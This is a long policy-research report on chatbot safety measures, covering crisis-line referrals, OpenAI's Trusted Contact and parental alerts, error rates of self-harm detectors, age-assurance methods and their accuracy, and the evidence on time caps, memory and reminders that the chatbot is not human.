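The two positive results rely on what people said they had done. In the Koko trial, only 41% of participants answered the follow-up question. If everyone who did not answer had ignored the referral, the shares would drop to 16.1% and 20.5%. Cohen and colleagues asked about whatever resources each person had received, so their result does not show that twice as many people called 988. A co-founder of Koko co-wrote both papers.

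The Dutch researchers recorded clicks directly and found no significant difference. However, clicks do not measure calls, and people who read the tailored message said they were slightly more likely to call later. More than a third of participants left before the end.

Another result from the Dutch trial may be more useful to chatbot designers. Normally, fewer than one in ten people with high scores on the self-test open the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, about a third of each group did, even though Van der Burgt and colleagues had excluded the people most willing to call. Both groups had to name their worry and then choose between a button to leave and a button for the helpline. Having to choose may have mattered more than any message, although people who volunteer for research may also be more willing to accept help.

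Repeating the exercise did not help in a smaller study without a comparison group. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. Their tool appeared whenever someone reported fairly low or higher suicidal intent. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded to it 87% of the time, but none of them reported using a crisis service afterward. Many said the services would not help or that they wanted to cope alone. Because the threshold was low, some of them may not have needed a crisis line at that moment.

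Search engines have offered automatic referrals for longer than chatbots have. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, analysed suicide-related searches from 2016 and 2017. At the time, Google showed helpline notices in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but Bing showed them only in the United States and Britain. If the notices changed what people searched for next, Google and Bing users should have differed more in Hong Kong and Taiwan than in the other two places. The researchers found no significant difference anywhere. They could not see phone calls, so the notices might have prompted calls without changing anyone's searches. They recommend keeping the notices because they found no sign of harm.

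Nobody appears to have published how many people contact a crisis line after ChatGPT or a similar chatbot refers them. ResourceBot is the closest comparison, but it followed fixed rules and could not hold a conversation. A chatbot like ChatGPT could ask what is stopping someone from calling and respond to what they say, which might work better than a menu. But the conversation might also meet their need to talk and leave them with less reason to call. An operator could test this by randomly varying how its chatbot makes referrals and counting how many users open a helpline's link. It would need the crisis lines' help to count calls.

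### Whether crisis lines lower risk

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible services for suicidal adults. Distress and suicidal thoughts usually fell during phone and text conversations with crisis lines. Results were weaker for an online peer-support forum, where 35% of the users surveyed felt better after visiting, 12% felt worse and the rest noticed no change.

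Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) were more critical of the evidence in an earlier review, *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*. They judged 80% of the 33 studies they found, published between 1990 and 2018, to be at high risk of bias. Most of the studies had no comparison group, which matters because people tend to call when they feel worst, and some would have calmed down without the call. Many also left out the callers in greatest danger. Spahn and colleagues did not rate the quality of their 24 studies, so they do not answer these objections.

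Only two of the 33 studies were randomised trials. The stronger one monitored 1,507 calls to an American network of crisis lines, the forerunner of 988. Callers more often seemed less suicidal by the end of the call if their counsellor had received a particular kind of training. This shows that a counsellor's skill matters, but not what would have happened to the callers if nobody had answered.

The quality of crisis lines varied widely. In a study of 1,431 American calls from 2003 and 2004, counsellors did not ask about suicidal thoughts in half the calls and fell below minimum standards in about one in six. Chatbots have often failed to ask the same question in tests, so a human line is not automatically safer. But a human line can do things a chatbot cannot, such as arrange a follow-up call. In one of the studies that Spahn and colleagues reviewed, 79% of 550 people who received follow-up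 calls said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. That is encouraging, but these people, like the Replika users who credited the app with saving them, were judging what would have happened without that help.

The public figures for 988 mostly measure its capacity. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, notes that the responsible federal agency mainly tracks the number of contacts, the share answered and wait times. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*, from the health policy organisation KFF, reports more than 23 million calls, texts and chats since the line opened in July 2022. In May 2026, 26 states answered at least 90% of their calls within the state, up from eight before the launch. A referral is more useful if someone answers, but these figures do not show how callers fared.

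In the survey reported in *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, 17.5% of those who sought help in a crisis contacted the 988 crisis line, while 39.8% turned to family or friends and 53.2% to health care providers. A chatbot that recommends only a crisis line therefore leaves out the people many users would prefer to talk to.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began introducing a way to alert one of those people in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, which works as follows:

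1. The user names another adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it.
2. Automated monitoring looks for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious danger.
3. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.
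5. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app.

The message gives the general reason for concern and asks the contact to check in. It does not quote or attach the conversation. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that if the user does not see the warning in step 3, nobody will review the conversation or notify the contact. This rule makes the system less like secret surveillance, but it also lets someone who does not want help say they were joking. OpenAI tells contacts that an alert may be mistaken and that they are not expected to act as counsellors. It also warns users that a contact may not be available right away.

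OpenAI has said little about how many people use the feature. A spokesperson told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, according to *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned, and a colleague who opened a new account was not told about it either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many alerts it has sent, how many were wrong or what happened afterward.

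Because people have to enrol, the feature may miss those who most need it. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may not want to name anyone. But people in peer support groups for suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Offering the feature to every new user would reach more people than leaving it in a settings menu.

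### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025 as part of a set of parental controls. The alerts work only if a parent's account is linked to the teenager's. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains that software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out.

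OpenAI's parental alerts differ from Trusted Contact mainly in who chooses the recipient. With Trusted Contact, an adult who has a violent husband can name a friend instead. The feature is only for adults, so a 16-year-old cannot use it to name an aunt instead of a parent. OpenAI acknowledges that its parental alerts will sometimes be wrong, but no figures on their use or accuracy appear to be public.

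### How many alerts would be right

An example shows why error rates matter so much. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are at risk of suicide. A detector finds 90% of those at risk, or 1,350 people, and misses 150. It also wrongly flags some of the 998,500 users who are not at risk.

| Share of the other users wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
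|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | About 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | About 999 | About 57% |

If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the people who are not at risk, nearly nine in ten of its flags would be wrong, because those people far outnumber the people at risk. Reducing that error rate to 0.1% would improve the accuracy of the alerts more than finding every person at risk would.

Human review can remove some of the wrong flags, but reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they dismiss 90% of the wrong flags in the first row and also 10% of the right ones. About 55% of the remaining alerts would then be right, but the system would miss 285 people at risk instead of 150. If each review took five minutes, the reviews would take about 945 hours a week, or roughly 24 full-time staff, for every million users. OpenAI describes its review team as small, so either few people have enrolled in Trusted Contact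 or its detector flags far fewer users than the one in this example.

### When an alert is worth the risk

Wrongly flagging someone does little harm if the chatbot only asks a direct question or shows a helpline. In the first row of the table, nearly 10,000 people would see an unnecessary message, and most could dismiss it in seconds. The chatbot should therefore ask the question or show the helpline even when the evidence of risk is weak.

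Human review intrudes more on privacy because employees would look into the cases of thousands of people who were not at risk, and some of those conversations might be about an affair or an illness. Even without a transcript, a mistaken alert to a friend could also expose something the user had told nobody else. Trusted Contact reduces both problems by asking for agreement in advance and warning the user before review. A user who has accepted those terms may reasonably prefer an occasional false alarm to having a real crisis missed.

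Sending the police is much harder to justify. If an operator sent them after every flag in the first row, officers would visit almost 10,000 people a week who were not at risk. A police visit can frighten or endanger someone in distress, and many Koko users avoided crisis lines because they feared such a visit. An operator should involve emergency services only when a trained person has found specific evidence of immediate danger and a less forceful response would come too late.

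Even a correct alert can be dangerous if it goes to a parent who is abusing the child. Reviewers should look for signs of abuse before sending an alert, but a teenager may never have mentioned the abuse. Letting teenagers name a second trusted adult would give reviewers someone else to contact.

People may also stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Some users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because it will not act on what they say. Neville (2025) warns in *When Help Isn't Fully Human* that people may not ask for help if they do not trust a service to keep their information private. In 2022 the American service Crisis Text Line stopped sharing anonymised conversations with a for-profit company it had created, after a public backlash. According to Coppersmith and colleagues, the evidence that people hide suicidal thoughts to avoid intervention is mixed, and it comes from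 research studies rather than chatbot use.

Even a modest loss of trust could cancel out the benefit of a better detector. If a fifth of the 1,500 people at risk in the example stopped mentioning suicide, the detector could find at most 1,080 people instead of 1,350. The number missed would rise from 150 to 420, and those who stopped mentioning suicide would no longer see a helpline.

Missed cases are still the strongest argument for alerts. For someone like Adam Raine, who wrote that he wanted to be found and stopped, an alert to a safe parent might have brought help that a phone number did not. Operators have good reason to offer alerts, but they should require stronger evidence for an alert than for a referral and publish how often their alerts are wrong. Contacts and parents could supply much of that information if operators asked them a few days later whether the person had been in danger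 and whether the alert had helped.

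## Finding out a user's age

OpenAI offers Trusted Contact only to adults and parental alerts only for teenagers, so it has to know which users are adults and which are teenagers. Other operators also need to know users' ages if their chatbots refuse romance with minors, or if a law such as California's requires them to protect children by default. Methods of age assurance range from asking for a birth date to scanning a passport, and the methods hardest to fool usually require the most personal data.

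### The main methods and how people evade them

With self-declaration, the user types a birth date or ticks a box. This collects almost no data and excludes nobody. A 12-year-old can get past it by lying, but it still identifies minors who tell the truth. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a study of Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI under Colorado's privacy law, lists the age given at sign-up among the ways these platforms can tell that a user is a minor.

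A phone's operating system or app store can also send apps an age signal. A parent typically enters the child's age when setting up the phone. A chatbot app asks the phone for an age range and receives, for example, "13 to 15", without a name or birth date. California will require operating systems to supply these ranges by 2027, and Texas requires app stores to verify ages, as Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*. One check can work for every app. But the signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered, and a child can avoid it by borrowing a parent's tablet.

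Age estimation uses software to guess a user's age from their face, voice or behaviour. For facial estimation, the user takes a selfie, and a model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates how old they are. Behavioural estimation, often called age inference, uses data the operator already has, such as when someone is active. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (McIlroy-Young, 2025) explains that a computer user can replace the webcam image with a deepfake or a video game character, though this is harder on modern phones. An older friend could also take the selfie. A teenager can evade behavioural estimation by opening a new account, which has little history to analyse.

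Verification relies on an official record. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and often takes a selfie to show that the document is theirs. A bank or government agency that already knows the user's age can confirm it instead.

Cryptographic proof of age reveals less about the user. A trusted issuer checks the document once and stores a digitally signed statement, such as "over 18", on the user's phone. The chatbot's software can check the signature without learning the user's name or birth date. A child can still borrow an adult's document or unlocked phone. If an operator checks ages only in some countries, users may be able to avoid the check with a VPN, which disguises their location.

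### How accurate face estimation is for teenagers

NIST, the US standards institute, tests face-estimation software on photographs of people whose ages it knows. Its main measure is the average gap between estimated and true age, in either direction. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best algorithms in 2024 misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average. Every algorithm estimated fewer than 35% of 13-year-olds to within a year of their true age.

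Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that a newer algorithm from the company Yoti did better that October, with an average error of 1.88 years for ages 13 to 16. But it placed only 57% of these teenagers in the correct age group, and it wrongly placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in the same group. An average error of nearly two years is too large to reliably tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

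Software is better at separating children from people well above the age limit than from people just above it. Some shops ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are 18, and NIST tests a similar rule by measuring the share of minors that the software judges to be 25 or older. In May 2024 the share ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% across algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best algorithm's share was down to 1.7% in a later round. This margin protects children, but a 20-year-old whose age the software estimates perfectly would still have to show a document.

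Australia's government-commissioned Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) found a similar weakness. Face estimation was 92% accurate for people aged 18 and over but less reliable within two or three years of 16, the country's minimum age for social media.

### Children whose voices pass as older

Young children often talk to chatbots instead of typing, so an operator might try to estimate their age from speech. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose audio models on recordings of 278 American children under 13. The models classed the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. GPT-4o had both the lowest rate, with 30-second clips, and the highest, with six-second clips. All three models also judged some children to be over 18.

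Such a check is much weaker if users can try again. In one test, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about each child 27 times with different background noise. It was wrong in only 6.1% of responses, but it classed 68% of the children as over 13 at least once.

Many voice products convert speech to text before the model receives it, which removes clues to age such as pitch. When Stewart and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT-4o only transcripts, each model classed more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13. The errors were even larger when a software fault scrambled recordings on the way to Gemini, which then estimated the children's average age at 37 instead of 7, without any warning that something was wrong.

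An operator must also decide how to treat a model's refusal to answer. GPT-4o's 42.5% error rate on the short clips excluded refusals. Counting each refusal as a child would lower the rate to 14.7%, and counting each as an adult would raise it to 80.1%. Published error rates are hard to compare unless companies explain how they treat refusals.

The researchers also tried treating a speaker as over 13 only when the model answered yes to that question and separately estimated an age of at least 13. This reduced errors to below 3% in ten of twelve tests. These models were not designed to estimate age, and purpose-built software can do better. The recordings included no teenagers or adults, so the study cannot show how often the models would mistake an adult for a child.

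### ChatGPT's age prediction

ChatGPT asks for a user's age at sign-up, and since January 2026 OpenAI has also estimated age from the user's behaviour as a check. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how their use changes over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses. If the company is unsure of a user's age, it applies the under-18 protections. Predictions can change, so a long-standing adult user may lose some features.

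OpenAI now puts users its system judges to be under 18 into a teen mode, launched in August 2026 and described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Their accounts stay open, but ChatGPT stops showing them advertisements and limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, dangerous challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting.

An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or an age estimate but not the images, and it stops predicting the user's age once Persona has verified it.

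OpenAI does not appear to have published the system's error rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who used ChatGPT each week. There is no equivalent figure for adults misclassified as minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from some of them.

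A later test suggests the system may miss even obvious signs. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posing as young teenagers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent roughly 1,000 prompts about puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents. None of the accounts moved to teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

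Testing a few accounts for a week cannot establish an error rate, and the system may need a longer history. But it should not need months of data to act when a user says they are 13. OpenAI could apply teen protections immediately and let adults who were joking appeal.

### Character.AI's checks

Character.AI's age checks have more serious consequences. According to Nolan (2025) in *Fortune*, the company announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November, and would be limited to two hours a day until then. According to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, the company's software infers age from the kinds of characters a user chooses, other activity and third-party data.

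According to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025), a user who disagrees with the result of Character.AI's age check can take a selfie, and only those who fail that step have to show ID. Persona handles the IDs and keeps them for a week, and Character.AI never sees them (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The checks began in the United States, and users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported no change.

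Character.AI does not appear to have published error rates either. An adult who is wrongly flagged as a minor and will not appeal loses the main reason for using the app, while on ChatGPT they would lose only some features.

### What moving the threshold does

Age-estimation software usually gives each user a score, and the operator chooses the score at which it treats someone as a minor. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users, 100,000 of whom are minors, and the software catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 adults, who make up a third of everyone flagged.

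The table compares this setting with two others, also invented.

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only clear cases | 70% | 1% (9,000) | 30,000 | 11% |
| Middle setting | 90% | 5% (45,000) | 10,000 | 33% |
| Flag anyone in doubt | 98% | 20% (180,000) | 2,000 | 65% |

Moving from the first setting to the second catches 20,000 more minors and flags 36,000 more adults, or about two adults per extra minor. Moving from the second to the third catches only 8,000 more minors and flags another 135,000 adults, or about 17 per extra minor. The ratio rises because the minors not yet caught are the ones who most resemble adults.

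The right setting depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If they just see fewer violent stories, an operator can reasonably flag anyone whose age is in doubt. If they lose access to the service, as on Character.AI, the third setting would shut out 180,000 adults unless they proved their age.

Many adults wrongly flagged as minors might refuse to prove their age. Lueks and colleagues cite a British poll in which only 37% of people were willing to show proof of age for social media. If the same share of the 45,000 adults flagged at the middle setting appealed, more than 28,000 would remain restricted. Appeals also give minors another chance to avoid the restrictions. If a fifth of the 90,000 flagged minors tried a selfie check and it wrongly passed a tenth of those who tried, 1,800 more minors would avoid the restrictions.

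### Whether age checks reduce harm

Even a perfect age check protects minors only if the restricted chatbot is safer for them and they do not switch to something worse.

The evidence on safety is mixed. In SAFE-Teen, models given the user's age and a set of rules handled romance and emotional dependence better, but they were no better at detecting indirect signs of suicide risk. Common Sense Media used accounts registered to 13-year-olds to send ChatGPT 201 messages that warranted a referral, before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode. After the launch, ChatGPT encouraged users to involve a trusted adult more often (94%, up from 87%) but named a crisis line less often (23%, down from 33%). OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two tests, so the teen mode may not explain either change.

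Ma and colleagues note that regulators assume accurate age checks will reduce risks to children. The available figures from social media only count accounts, so they are not enough to confirm this. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts belonging to under-16s in Australia, where a minimum age for social media took effect in December 2025. Some of these children may have opened new accounts or moved to other apps, and the figure does not measure changes in their sleep or depression. Australia's online safety regulator has commissioned a study that should be more informative because it will follow young people for at least two years.

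Age checks on adult sites appear to have moved some users elsewhere. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied internet searches in American states that began requiring them. Searches for a large site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for one that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The data covered people of all ages, so they cannot show whether minors saw less pornography. The study also did not measure harm.

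A 15-year-old who can no longer use Character.AI might move to an app with fewer safeguards or spend more time with friends. Because the age checks began in the United States, researchers could have compared American teenagers with those in other countries over the same months. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so there is still no good evidence that age checks on chatbots have reduced harm.

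### Privacy, anonymity and access

To identify children, an operator may have to check everyone, so most of the people who hand over data may be adults. An ID shows a name, a face and often an address, although the operator only needs to know whether someone is over 18. These documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said attackers might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled appeals about users' ages.

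Anonymity matters especially for chatbots because people tell them things they have told nobody else. A woman who wants to ask about leaving a violent husband may give up if she first has to show her passport. Behavioural estimation spares most users from showing a document, but it requires the operator to analyse how everyone uses the chatbot. OpenAI lets eligible users avoid this analysis by submitting a selfie or an ID to verify their age with Persona.

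Age checks can also exclude people who are entitled to use a service. Some adults and many teenagers have no official ID. In Germany, for example, people need one only from the age of 16. Estimating age from a face requires no ID, but it may be less accurate for some skin colours and for people with facial differences. McIlroy-Young expects it to fail more often for poorer users, who may have worse cameras and lighting. Ma and colleagues found that research on age assurance rarely identifies who is responsible when a check wrongly excludes a child, or how the child can challenge the decision.

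Supporters of age checks reply that better design can solve much of this. An outside company can check the document and then delete it, and a cryptographic proof can confirm a user's age without revealing their identity to the operator. In an Australian study cited by Lueks and colleagues, people of all ages were more comfortable with such proofs than with any other method.

Cryptographic proof is a good safeguard against operators building up files of passports. A promise to delete images is less reassuring, because users cannot check that the company has deleted them and the images can leak before then. Neither helps someone who has no identity document. Face estimation counted as privacy-friendly in the Australian trial, but Lueks and colleagues disagree because a face is sensitive data that the company usually did not have before.

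### Protecting every user alike

An operator can avoid age checks by giving everyone the protections meant for children. Britain's code on children's data allows this, as Lueks and colleagues explain, and so does California's Adam's Law. Nobody has to show an ID, and no minor goes unprotected because software mistook them for an adult. Vulnerable adults benefit too. Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and Thongbue Wongbandue was 76, so even a perfect age check would have given them the adult version.

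The main objection to applying children's rules to everyone is that adults would lose things they may reasonably want, such as romantic role-play or violent fiction. That is a strong argument against applying every rule to adults, but not against stopping a chatbot from explaining suicide methods or claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

Operators should therefore apply those basic protections to all users and check ages only for features that are acceptable for adults but not for children. Mistakes about age would then do less harm. If the software mistook a 14-year-old for an adult, the teenager might still find a romantic character, but it would not claim to be real or give information about suicide methods.

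## Limits on time, memory and human-like features

Once an operator knows a user's age, or decides to treat all users alike, it still has to choose what to limit. Companies and legislators have adopted most of the limits below without good evidence that they work. Each limit targets a different step toward harm.

| Limit | Step it targets | Trials with chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Mistaking it for a person, or becoming attached to it | None of repeated reminders |
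| Break reminders | Carrying on out of habit | None |
| Session and daily caps | Long use that displaces sleep and company | Only of giving up AI completely |
| Memory off | Attachment, and carrying a delusion into new chats | Yes for attachment, none for delusions |
| Notifications off | Coming back because the chatbot sent a message | None |
| Bans on claims of feeling or romance | Attachment | Only as part of a broader change in manner |
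| Less sycophantic training | Distorted judgement and preferring the chatbot to people | Yes, for up to three weeks |
| Parental controls | Unsupervised use by a child | None |
| No open-ended chat for minors | Any relationship with a character | None |

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

New York's law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users, at least once every three hours, that the chatbot is not a person and has no human emotions. Supporters expect users who keep this in mind to become less dependent on the chatbot.

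Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, dispute the idea that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot weakens their attachment to it. Their opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (February 2026) draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. As UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains, they argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond.

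The two researchers also argue that reminding people that a companion is artificial could hurt them. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that people can feel both supported by a companion and sad that it is artificial. A reminder could make someone who has nobody else feel more alone, and the researchers warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

There is good evidence that knowing a chatbot is not human does not prevent attachment. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a person who knew their companion was not human, exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it, and still grieved when an update made it colder. The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* also felt guilt and grief despite knowing this. But researchers found these people through posts about their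 attachment, which anyone who kept their distance because the chatbot was artificial would have had no reason to write. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that an earlier study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts about Replika shows what dependence can look like but not how common it is.

The claim that reminders do harm is more speculative, and no experiment since February appears to have tested it by randomly assigning companion users to receive reminders or not. In the closest study, Cheng and colleagues found that telling people an AI had written a flattering reply did not reduce the reply's influence on them. But that study tested a single label in an imagined dispute, so it is weak evidence about the effect of interrupting a lonely person with a notice every three hours.

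The argument also concerns people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. Thongbue Wongbandue did not know, and an honest answer might have kept him at home. Operators should therefore make their chatbots answer truthfully whenever someone asks whether they are talking to a person, and correct anyone who seems confused. Operators can do both without timed reminders. Where the law requires such reminders, an operator could vary their wording at random and measure whether users feel lonelier afterwards.

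### Break reminders and time caps

Break reminders suggest stopping but let the user carry on. ChatGPT has shown them during long sessions since August 2025, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people stop after seeing one.

Gambling sites have used similar messages for longer. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied an online slot machine that showed a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive games. After a plain message, 0.67% of sessions ended there, compared with 1.39% after a message that also said few people play for so long and corrected common false beliefs about winning. The second message roughly doubled the rate, but nearly 99% of sessions continued. People who have played 1,000 games in a row may be unusually hard to interrupt, and a chat has natural pauses that a slot machine lacks. Still, the result gives reason to expect little from a reminder that users can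 dismiss with one tap.

More forceful obstacles have their own drawbacks. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write short texts with a chatbot that put obstacles in their way, such as hiding its reply 15 seconds after showing it. All six obstacles made the work slower and more demanding, and participants changed how they worked to cope. The study didn't examine companionship or ways to reduce use, but Chen and Gero had already rejected long waits between messages because the waits might feel punitive.

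A cap ends the session whether or not the user wants to stop. The closest trial with chatbot users had them stop completely, which is stricter than any cap. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, spent more time socialising and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again.

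Productivity, rather than company, was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of these people, and some wrote that without AI they had asked other people for help. A cap of two hours a day would still let people take most such requests to ChatGPT. The statistical evidence for the loneliness result was also fairly weak (p = 0.03), and participants knew which group they were in. So the trial is better evidence that AI displaces small everyday contacts than that a cap would help someone who talks to a companion chatbot all evening.

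Trials of screen-time limits come closer to testing a cap, but on social media and other screen use rather than chatbots. Melissa Hunt and colleagues (2018) asked 143 American students either to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day or carry on as usual. After three weeks, the group with limits was less lonely and less depressed. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2022) gave adults a tool for setting their own limits on distracting apps, which reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. In a Danish trial with 181 children and teenagers (Schmidt-Persson and colleagues, 2024), families cut leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks, and the children had fewer behavioural difficulties.

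These results suggest that people can cut down and sometimes feel better for it. But the participants had agreed to try, and a teenager under a legal cap may not have. Cutting back on Instagram also means losing less conversation than having a companion chatbot that shuts off at nine o'clock.

China's limits on gaming show what can happen without that agreement. From 2019, under-18s could play online games for only 90 minutes on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell after the rule began. Their data did not include ages, so adults who played more could have hidden a fall among minors. The data also did not cover every game or the stricter limits of 2021. A child can borrow an adult's account for a chatbot as easily as for a game, so California's default cap of two hours a day for children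 could fail in the same way.

A time cap affects only heavy users, even if nobody evades it. The heaviest user in the trial by MIT and OpenAI averaged less than 28 minutes a day and would never have reached a two-hour limit. The cap would stop people like the teenagers mentioned in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Character.AI, but no trial has studied such users. A cap could also cut off someone who has just mentioned suicide, so operators should let such a conversation continue until the chatbot has asked about immediate danger and offered human help.

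### Memory and notifications off by default

Turning off persistent memory could weaken attachment by making the chatbot seem less like someone who knows the user. Two large trials suggest that this effect is small in ordinary adults. In the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier chats made people see it as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3 points on a 100-point scale, but had no effect on their emotional or social health.

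*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, others used one that received their answers to a questionnaire, and others used one that received no information about them. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but memory did not speed this up. In a test of over-reliance, memory also did not make them accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions.

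Memory may have had smaller effects. When the chatbot had memory, the number of personal details people shared rose faster, and they accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions. Akbulut and colleagues had not planned these comparisons as main tests and did not correct for how many they made, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

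Neither trial examined delusions, for which the case against memory is stronger because memory can carry a false theory into a new chat. Turning memory off would not help within a single conversation that lasts for weeks, and the chatbot would lose any record that a user was suicidal in an earlier chat. A better default might be to keep safety information but discard the persona's shared history with the user, though nobody has tested this.

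Character.AI has had new characters email users to draw them into more chats, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*. No trial appears to have randomly assigned users to have a chatbot's notifications on or off. In a two-week trial of phone notifications by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019), people who received them in three batches a day felt less stressed and more productive, while those who received none felt more anxious and worried about missing something. That worry makes sense when the messages come from friends. But a message that a companion chatbot sends to restart a conversation carries no news from anyone, so users lose very little by having such messages turned off, even if the benefit proves small.

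### Bans on claims of feeling or romance

A chatbot that says it misses the user may encourage the user to become attached to it. Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing a ban on such claims, because they compared colder chatbots with "relationship-seeking" versions that simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences. After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100, and more likely to believe that AI is really conscious, by 5 points.

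The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics. The pattern is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis, and the relationship-seeking versions did not measurably worsen people's mental or social health.

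How far a ban goes could matter a lot. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model and lower with the most intense one, which people found less appealing. An operator could therefore make an effusive companion more attractive by toning it down a little. The other extreme also had a drawback, since 15.8% of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

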